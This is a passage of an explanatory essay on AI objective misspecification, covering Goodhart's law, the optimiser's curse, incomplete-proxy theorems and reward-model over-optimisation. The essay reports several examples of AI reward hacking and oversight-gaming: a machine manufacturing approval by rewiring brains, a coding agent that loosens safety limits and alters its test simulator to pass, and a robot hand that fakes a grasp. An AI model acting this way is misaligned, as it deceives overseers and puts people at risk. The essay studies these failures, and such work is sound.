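A reader of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of Loosemore's essay, made the same point using labels for two definitions. Suppose programmers try to define benevolence and write B001 when they wanted B002. The machine may work out that they wanted B002. But if it chooses actions by how much B001 they produce, it would have no reason to switch, because switching would lead to less B001.

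Loosemore argues that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities are uncertain, and it often has to cut a calculation short. If its makers told it that the dopamine plan was an error, it could go ahead only by treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing they are not. Loosemore also thinks that a machine able to ignore such strong evidence would have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

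This argument works for mistakes about facts. Suppose the machine believes that a new drug will make people smile, and its makers show that it has misread the trial. If it ignores them, it will get fewer smiles. A habit of ignoring evidence would make it bad at almost everything, and people would notice early on. But if its makers say that they never meant it to maximise smiles, that doesn't correct any of its predictions. The machine can agree with them, and its plan will still produce as many smiles as it expected. A badly defined goal also may not show up during development, when the machine can get smiles only by pleasing people.

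So the story contains no contradiction, but it depends on an assumption about the machine's design, and Loosemore is more persuasive when he criticises that assumption. He suggests including *checking code*, a part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea in 2011, but warned that a machine built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first. He thinks Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that efficiency outranks every other instruction.

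If the program treats human approval as one more quantity to maximise, the machine can raise its score by manufacturing it. Making approval a condition that every plan must meet turns it into a side constraint, like the rule that forbids the surgeon to kill, so the machine may not rewire anyone without permission. The programmers still have to specify what counts as asking, because a machine that describes its plan as "a treatment to improve mood" might get a yes that a fuller description would not. But an honest request for permission may be easier to specify than human happiness, so requiring approval could make the programmers' task easier, though it would not complete it.

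Loosemore also doubts that anyone will build a machine that reasons from explicit goals and maximises expected utility. When he wrote, no such system had come close to human intelligence, whereas about seven billion human brains had reached it by a different method. In his view, brains satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single badly written goal controls everything. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence requires a maximiser. He also predicts that even a badly designed maximiser would notice its own inconsistency and rebuild itself more safely. That doesn't follow, because a machine that maximises B001 would also judge redesigns by how much B001 they would produce.

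### What current models show

Hibbard was right about ordinary recognition. Current models that accept images can readily tell a drawing of a smiley from a photograph of a happy person, and can explain why only the photograph is evidence that somebody is happy. They gained this ability before anyone built a machine powerful enough to rearrange the galaxy. The remaining dispute is about how much the ability helps.

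Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that a machine's understanding of human values helps more than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have acknowledged. He agrees that they never expected advanced machines to be unable to understand human values, and that making a machine pursue those values is a separate problem. But he thinks they also expected difficulty with an intermediate task, producing a function that people could use to find out how good any outcome is. A machine might understand human values and still be no use for this, because it could lie or stay silent. OpenAI's GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and generally follows the intention behind an instruction rather than the literal words. Barnett concludes that models like it are on the way to doing the intermediate task about as well as a person could.

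One of Barnett's main examples is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man in a wheelchair sees his mother trapped in a burning building. He has a device that can bring about any outcome he specifies, but it doesn't understand English, so he tells it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He cares about her life, her health, her state of mind and much else, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the wisher's entire morality. Barnett takes this to mean that specifying all those value judgements in the wish was a large part of the problem. A language model can now supply many of them on request.

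Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's *preferences*, and complicated preferences are harder to instil than simple ones. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it, and that it was about what a machine would have to want, not what it could understand.

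Both men can be largely right about the history, which Barnett says matters less than the current arguments. The practical question is whether having a good judge of outcomes makes it easier to build a machine that acts on the judgements. One commenter summarised Barnett's position as the claim that a programmer no longer has to write out human values, because a short piece of code can tell the machine to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and follow its reasoning as it happened.

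That difference removes one obstacle, but it does not make the judge reliable when a powerful machine searches for whatever the judge rates most highly. Suppose the judge gives one plan in a million a score that is far too high. Someone who asks it about ten plans a day will take about 270 years, on average, to come across one. A machine that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand, and it will choose one of them if they score higher than the plans that are really good. Developers who reward language models for users' approval already face a version of this problem.

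Other commenters questioned the line between knowing and caring. They asked on what grounds anyone could say that a model only predicts people's preferences and does not share them, if it reliably does what people intend. No one proposed a test that everyone accepted. Vojta Kovarik suggested that current models do care about our preferences, and that the difficulty is to make powerful systems care *robustly*. They would have to be free of competing goals, correctly extend what they had learned to new situations, and keep doing so under much stronger optimisation.

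Good behaviour in a current model is evidence that its training has shaped what it does as well as what it knows, which counts against the reply that it merely understands us. But the machine in Yudkowsky's story also behaves well while it is weak. We can't infer from current models' ordinary conversations which goal a much more capable successor would pursue, or whether it would pursue a goal the way that machine does. A system that acts mainly from trained habits might never look for the plan that produces the most smiles.

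### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion has the same source

Aliman and Kester argue that stories like these share an error with total utilitarianism's preference for an enormous population of barely good lives. They call it the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". The people who write the utility function treat themselves as remote observers. They score each outcome by the welfare of those who will live in it and leave out their own reaction to the prospect. They are then horrified by the outcome that scores highest.

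Aliman and Kester accept that some of the stories also involve a badly chosen goal. Smiling is not the same as well-being. One account in psychology divides well-being into positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement, and a person with a paralysed face would hardly have all five. But Aliman and Kester think a better definition is not enough. A machine given the goal of making all people flourish might secretly kill most of humanity, leaving only a few people who knew nothing of the killing and all flourished.

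Aliman and Kester propose a utility function based on how people today would judge the whole transition from the present state, through an action, to an outcome. Virtual reality could help people experience possible futures before rating them, and society would revise the function as it learned more. They point out that people already living in a world like Parfit's Z might find it repugnant to move to the smaller, happier population A, perhaps because most of them would have to die out or be killed. They also claim that impossibility theorems such as Arrhenius's do not apply to rankings that take the evaluators' mental states into account.

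The comparison is right that, in both kinds of case, almost everyone recoils from the outcome with the highest number. But a count of smiles is a proxy for happiness, and it ranks paralysed faces highly because it no longer tracks happiness. Correcting the measurement would remove the problem. In Parfit's comparison, the numbers are stipulated to measure welfare perfectly and Z still has the higher total, so better measurement would not help.

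The secret killings are closer to population ethics, but their source is ordinary. They follow from judging a world by how well its surviving members live, as the average view does, and Hibbard had warned about that in 2001. A function that counted each death as a large loss would rule them out without referring to anyone's reaction. It would also rule out the move from Z to A, which is repugnant because people die, whereas nobody has to die in Parfit's comparison.

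Altering people to be easily satisfied is the best candidate for a shared source of repugnant conclusions and proxy failures. If welfare is only satisfaction, the would-be novelist is better off after the operation that leaves her content in an empty room, and anyone who objects is rejecting the result of a correct calculation, much as opponents of Z do. If welfare also includes writing the novel, or living as she chose to before the operation, satisfaction was only a proxy. People who disagree about welfare will therefore disagree about whether this is a repugnant conclusion or a proxy failure.

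The proposed remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis. A machine scored on how people react to its plans can raise its score by changing the people, which is the error Hibbard conceded. Relying only on the reactions of people as they are now would prevent this, but Aliman and Kester want the function to change as society does, and the machine would help change society. The remedy also doesn't clearly avoid Arrhenius's result. Scoring transitions allows people in different starting positions to rank populations differently, but if people in one position rank every population they could bring about, that ranking is complete and must violate at least one of his conditions.

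People's reactions may also be mistaken. If Huemer is right that we recoil from Z partly because we can't grasp large numbers, a function based on our reactions would repeat the mistake. Virtual reality could show someone a drab afternoon in Z, but not a thousand billion lives.

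## What is lost when the objective or the model leaves something out

Smiles made a bad reward because a machine could produce them without making anyone happy. But maximising a number can also go wrong when everything it counts is worth having. Suppose a planner chooses sites for windmills by how much electricity they will produce. She also wants the nearby villages to stay quiet, but her objective doesn't include noise. Her forecast assumes that the wind will blow as it does now, although windmills slow it down. And she measured the wind at each site for only a week, so some of her readings are too high and others too low.

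Any of these gaps can lead her to a bad plan, and they need different fixes. Even if she knew exactly how much electricity every plan would produce, she might still put windmills next to people's bedrooms, because her objective would still leave out noise. Adding turbine noise to the objective would protect the villages but would not improve her forecasts.

### Goods that the objective does not name

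Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only through a robot. She cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but can name only some of them in the robot's objective, so the robot maximises a proxy that depends on $J$ attributes, with $J$ smaller than $L$. The model makes these assumptions:

- Her true utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
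- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it names.
- The robot moves only through possible states and eventually raises the proxy as far as it can go, or without limit if it has no maximum.

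According to their first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Suppose we divide 100 units between two goods. True utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the first good.

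| First good / second good | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 / 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 95 / 5 | 95 | 12.0 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

For the first thirty units, the proxy and true utility rise together, so someone watching would conclude that the proxy works. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. Past 80/20, the person is worse off than before she switched the robot on. The final unit reduces true utility the most, adding 0.05 to the first good's contribution and taking 1 from the second's.

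True utility cannot fall below 10 here, because the second good cannot fall below zero and losing all of it lowers utility by only a limited amount. In the second theorem, the loss has no such limit if, for every level of utility, however low, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. For any level we choose, optimising the proxy will then push utility below it, provided the floor of some attribute missing from the proxy is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy, every starting state and every method of optimisation the robot might use. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot could maximise some incomplete proxy without utility staying below the chosen level.

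Among the states that reach the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. If the unnamed attribute is still above its floor in that state, the robot can reduce it a little more and raise the score further. The states with the highest proxy scores must therefore lie below the level.

The two-good example fits this theorem if we replace the square roots with logarithms to base 2. Utility at 20/80 is then 10.6. If the robot can reduce the second good to 1 unit, utility ends at 6.6. If it can reduce it to a hundredth of a unit, utility ends at about 0, and at a ten-thousandth it ends at −6.6. Drinking water might be such a good, since no amount of something else makes up for a lack of it.

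Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to software that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, a limit representing users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the software's objective, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. If revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, total utility is 18.8. It rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 as the software reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The final total would be the same if the designers had chosen any other pair.

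### When an incomplete objective does no harm

These results depend on the goods competing for the same resources. Suppose each good in the square-root example had its own budget, with 100 units available for the first and 80 for the second. The robot could raise the first from 20 to 100 without reducing the second, and true utility would rise from 13.4 to 18.9. A good left out of the objective may even help produce one that is included. For example, a bakery that maximises bread sales will maintain its ovens even if its objective doesn't mention them. The model excludes such cases by assuming that more of any attribute always uses up resources.

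Competition does no harm if the goods can replace each other. If true utility were the number of units, the total would be 100 at every split, and the robot could move everything to the first good without doing damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resources. Over-optimisation tends to follow when an attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, because the robot then keeps putting resources into something that adds little utility.

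A high enough floor also helps. If a law guaranteed the second good at least 30 units, the robot would stop at 70/30, where true utility is 13.8, still higher than at the start. So the theorems do not show that every incomplete objective is disastrous. The risk depends on whether the unnamed goods use the same resources as the named ones, how far the unnamed goods can fall, and how much that fall would matter.

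### Keeping the objective up to date

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy leaves out. The proxy can then be true utility with the omitted attributes held at their present values, so any rise in it is a real gain. Suppose three goods have 10, 50 and 40 units, utility is again the sum of square roots, and the proxy includes only the first two goods. The robot can move to 30, 30 and 40, which raises utility from 16.6 to 17.3. In the two-good example, though, the robot could do nothing, because every unit added to the first good has to come from the second. It is also hard to stop a robot from affecting things nobody listed, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge.

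Their other remedy is to let the person change the proxy as the world changes. This does not help if the robot may be arbitrarily wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of a good the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The person could then rule out a loss only by switching the robot off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can base the proxy on whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, and small increases in the proxy will be real improvements.

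At 20/80 in the two-good example, an extra unit of the first good is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of the second, so she names the first as the proxy. If she checks after every ten units, she will stop the robot at 50/50, where an extra unit of either good is worth the same. If she checks only after seventy units, the split will be 90/10 and utility will have fallen to 12.6, below its starting level. The robot must therefore change the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts, and it must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy.

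Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If she repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the others alone, the world converges on the best possible state, provided that $U$ and $C$ are smooth and returns diminish. With the three goods above, the robot would first even out the 10 and the 50 to get two 30s, then even out one of those with the 40, and so on until each good had a third of the total.

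But to choose which attributes to name, the person has to compare the sensitivities of all $L$, including those she leaves out. She can do that if she left out community well-being because she couldn't write a formula for it, but not if she never thought of it. So the remedies work for goods that are hard to specify, but much less well for goods that people notice only after losing them.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

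If updating is impossible, designers have to put everything into the objective at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information this would take. They assume a machine that predicts the effects of its actions perfectly and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and they compare it with two baselines. The first is a machine with an untrained network for choosing actions, which is useless but mostly harmless, like a humanoid robot that falls over and stays there. The second is a very capable machine that maximises an arbitrary reward, which may rearrange the world into something nobody can live in. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between these two.

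In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $q$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $p$ the chance that any given outcome is attainable, and $v$ the share of the time that the machine has to produce a safe one. The objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about the designers' preferences:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

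The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The factor $1/p$ appears because the machine may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the objective has to provide roughly $1/p$ alternatives.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the machine has to succeed half the time, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. That is a manageable size, but Marklund and colleagues have far larger figures in mind. For them, an outcome is a record of everything the machine will observe. Each one might take terabytes to specify, and the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

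Whether the true figure is closer to half a megabyte or to billions of terabytes depends on how much one judgement reveals about others. The main theorem assumes that it reveals nothing, so learning that one blackout is bad would not help the machine evaluate the next. People's preferences are much more regular than that. A second theorem allows the machine to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly reduces the requirement, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group such as "the lights stay on" contains an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable machine can nearly always reach one of them, so the factor $1/p$ would be close to 1. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work, so the theorem gives conditions for catastrophe but does not show that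 real objectives meet them.

One of their examples shows the mechanism more clearly than the bound does. A utility company rewards a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, for reducing power cuts and passing regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of power cuts but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never get a change to the software accepted. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but it can't list every such trick in advance.

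### Effects that the model does not predict

A planner with a sound objective can still have a faulty model of the world. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills but forgets that windmills affect the wind.

Suppose our planner now cares only about total electricity, so her objective is complete. She has 100 windmills to place in two valleys. A lone windmill produces 2 megawatts in the windier valley and 1.6 in the other. Every windmill in a valley reduces the output of all the windmills there by 0.5%, but her model leaves this out.

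| Plan | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 in the windier valley | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| 50 in each valley | 50 × 2 + 50 × 1.6 = 180 | 50 × 1.5 + 50 × 1.2 = 135 |

She chooses the first plan and gets 35 megawatts less than she could have had. Changing her objective to penalise slowing the wind would not help, because her model would predict no slowing and both plans would get a penalty of zero.

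Small trials could mislead her too. Two windmills would produce 3.96 megawatts instead of the predicted 4, a difference that ordinary changes in the weather would hide. The error becomes serious only at the scale she wants to build. If she put 150 windmills in the windier valley, the model would predict 300 megawatts, but she would get 75, which is less than she would get from 100 windmills. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one.

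If she built in stages, she would see after twenty windmills that she had 36 megawatts instead of 40, and she could revise the model before placing the rest. Like updating the proxy, building in stages works if the damage appears gradually and she can respond in time. She could take down a windmill, but she couldn't refill an aquifer or bring back a species that her model had left out.

### The optimiser's curse

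Even when the objective is complete and the model has no systematic error, the estimates can be noisy, each as likely to be too high as too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who then chooses the option with the highest estimate should still expect to be disappointed.

Let there be $k$ options, all worth exactly 0. Each estimate is 0 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the chance that a single estimate is below $x$. The highest estimate is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has a probability of $\Phi(x)^k$. For ten options and $x = 1.5$, this is $0.933^{10}$, or about one half. So half the time, the best-looking of ten worthless options appears to be worth more than 1.5. Its average apparent value, with $\phi$ as the bell curve of the errors, is

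$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \phi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx.$$

| Number of options | Average apparent value of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Comparing more options raises the estimated value of the winner without raising its actual value. If a windmill has to be worth 1 to cover its cost, a planner comparing ten worthless sites will usually find one that appears to be worth at least that much, and build there.

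The curse does not require the options to be equal. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value, and call the chosen option $c$ and the truly best one $b$. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $V_c$ is never less than $V_b$. The estimate for $b$ is right on average, and $b$ is at least as good as whatever she chose. Therefore

$$E[V_c] \ge E[V_b] = \mu_b \ge E[\mu_c].$$

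On average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can change the choice. The gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because errors then change the choice less often. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have errors of standard deviation 1. When neighbouring options' true values differ by 1, the average gap is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the average gap is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

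If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best choice, and the decision-maker only needs to expect less from it. A different option may be better when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, which is accurate to within about a coin. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 60 is a worse choice than the box labelled 50.

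### Correcting the estimates, and choosing a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a view of how good such options tend to be before anyone evaluates them. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $V$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the expected true value is

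$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m).$$

This moves every estimate towards the mean, and moves noisy ones further. If true values and errors both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. The highest of 1,000 estimates will then average about 4.6, while the option it belongs to is worth 2.3 on average, so halving the estimate corrects it exactly. She doesn't need a further correction for having picked the highest estimate, because this one already gives each option's expected value given the estimates, and she used only the estimates to choose.

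For the boxes, suppose we believe that they typically hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. The errors on the nine unreliable labels have a standard deviation of about 8.6. Treating everything as roughly normal, we get

$$45 + \frac{25}{25 + 73} \times (60 - 45) \approx 48.8.$$

The estimate for the box with the reliable label stays at almost 50, so we correctly choose that box. But if we had believed that the number of coins varies more from box to box, with a standard deviation of 10, the fraction would have been 100/173, the corrected estimate for the other box would have been 53.7, and we would have chosen the wrong box. We can't determine from these two labels which belief is right.

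Several readers of the same essay objected that it doesn't say which prior to use. This is a serious problem because, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the correction no longer removes the bias if the prior differs from the real distribution of values. A prior that is too narrow can also make good projects look worse than they are. If she halves every estimate because most projects are mediocre, a project really worth 20 may look worth only 10, and she may turn it down for a safe alternative worth 12.

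With many comparable options, she can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. If 1,000 estimates have a variance of 2, and she knows that errors account for 1, the true values must account for the other 1. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. Smith and Winkler used this method, as did an overlapping paper published a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the later paper. But the method requires many similar options and some knowledge of the size of the errors, and the donor considering research into positronium has no large record of comparable projects.

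Shrinking the forecasts also can't correct a systematic error in the model. If the planner reduced both her forecasts by the same proportion, the plan with all 100 windmills in one valley would still have the higher forecast.

### Types of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

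| Type | Why the proxy and the goal separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | A coach picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | High scores lie in a range where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit |
| Causal | The action itself breaks the link | A teacher changes pupils' marks, and they have learned nothing more |
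| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Rat catchers paid by the tail let the rats go |

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, so people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The paper uses the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse.

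Noisy estimates produce the regressional type of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid it, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest type to beat, using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible. A good prior corrects the overestimate of the option that scores highest, but the decision-maker will still sometimes choose the wrong option because the measurements contain too little information.

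The windmills are an example of the causal type, since building them changes the wind. They also resemble the extremal type, which *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes as using a model that omits factors which dominate after optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a causal example from language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, but selecting for length does not make answers more informative.

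Omitted goods fit the scheme less neatly. The two-good example looks extremal because the proxy tracks true utility only up to 50/50, but the failure comes from the robot spending resources that the person wanted for something else, not from a wrong measurement or a changed relationship. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional type is far from what Goodhart was describing. The labels matter less than the remedies, because noise calls for a better prior, unforeseen effects for a better model, and omitted goods for a fuller or more frequently revised objective.

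### Whether pushing a proxy further still helps

A proxy that is wrong in some cases may still be worth maximising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when increasing the proxy further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful.

Suppose someone uses a register of heights to find tall people. If the errors are a centimetre or two, the people with the tallest entries will be tall. But if one entry in ten thousand has a stray digit in front, so that 172 centimetres becomes 1,172, the tallest entries will all be typing mistakes, and the people they describe will be of average height. Errors like these have a *heavy tail*, which means that extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve.

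El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the errors have nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. In one of their cases, the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$, then among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold $m$, the goal averages about

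$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m.$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, this is $0.8m$, the same fraction as in the Bayesian correction. The proxy becomes nearly useless for ranking the top options, because the correlation within that group falls towards zero. But the goal still rises with the threshold, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*.

In their other case, the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Raising the proxy then drives the goal towards its minimum. With one choice of settings, the goal averages 1 among all options, about 0.01 among those with a proxy score above 10, and about 0.0001 among those above 100. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is. It also matters whether large errors coincide with low true values,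 as they might if people with poor results had the most reason to inflate their figures.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several distributions. Optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

These results are hard to apply in advance, because a designer who could observe the error would not need the proxy. Designers also learn little about the tail from ordinary experience, since extreme errors are rare until someone searches for high scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal. If ten clerks had copied the register independently, taking the middle of their ten entries for each person would remove almost every stray digit. Combining ten measures would not help the designers of the recommendation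 software if all ten counted clicks and none measured the well-being of the community.

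## User approval and test scores as rewards for language models

Developers of language models have no formula for a good answer. A computer can check whether a sum is right, but not whether an explanation is clear or a letter of condolence is tactful. So developers collect human judgements and train a *reward model* to predict them. This model scores each answer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

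*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. In the second step, this model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the reward model learns from many such choices. If $R(A)$ is the score of answer A, then

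$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

When two answers have the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for the traveller's utilities.

Her utilities came from gambles, which measured how much she preferred one city to another. A reward model's scores come from how often people choose one answer over another, which can be quite different from how much they prefer it. If 99 people in 100 prefer a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, the correct version scores about 4.6 points higher. If people split evenly between two pieces of medical advice, one of which is dangerous, both get the same score.

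The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, called best-of-$n$ selection, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes $n$ answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

Both methods also favour whatever the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model trained on those scores can raise them by apologising more, whether or not an apology is warranted.

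### The over-optimisation curve

To find out when higher scores stop meaning better answers, researchers need to know how good the answers are, but asking people to judge enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised answers against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score stood for true utility, and the smaller model's score was the proxy.

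They measured the amount of optimisation by how far it had moved the language model from its starting point. If the starting model gives answer $x$ a probability of $Q(x)$, and the optimised one gives it $P(x)$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them is

$$\sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the optimised model and the original is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows as the optimised model concentrates on answers that the original rarely gave. For best-of-$n$ selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, whatever the answers are. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10.

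The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and his colleagues found that this curve fitted best-of-$n$ selection:

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ measures how fast the score rises at the start, and $b$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. The table uses invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, which put the peak at $d = 5$.

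| $d$ | Number of answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

With these values the peak is out of practical reach, since even the experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, where $d$ is about 3.2. But if $b$ is 0.2, the peak comes at $d = 2.5$, after only about 1,400 answers. Smaller reward models had larger values of $b$ in the experiments, so the peak came sooner.

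Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, $d\,(a - b \log d)$. It also moved the language model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

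Gao and his colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the unfamiliar answers that strong optimisation produces. The reward model learned to judge typical answers from the starting model, and its scores become less reliable as the answers become less typical. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, since selecting harder for high scores still helps when the goal and an independent error both follow bell curves.

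A gold model can't show everything that goes wrong with human judgements. The experiment measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but the labels may also differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Its judges approved of what they saw, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have given the hand a high score.

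### Penalties, more data and retraining

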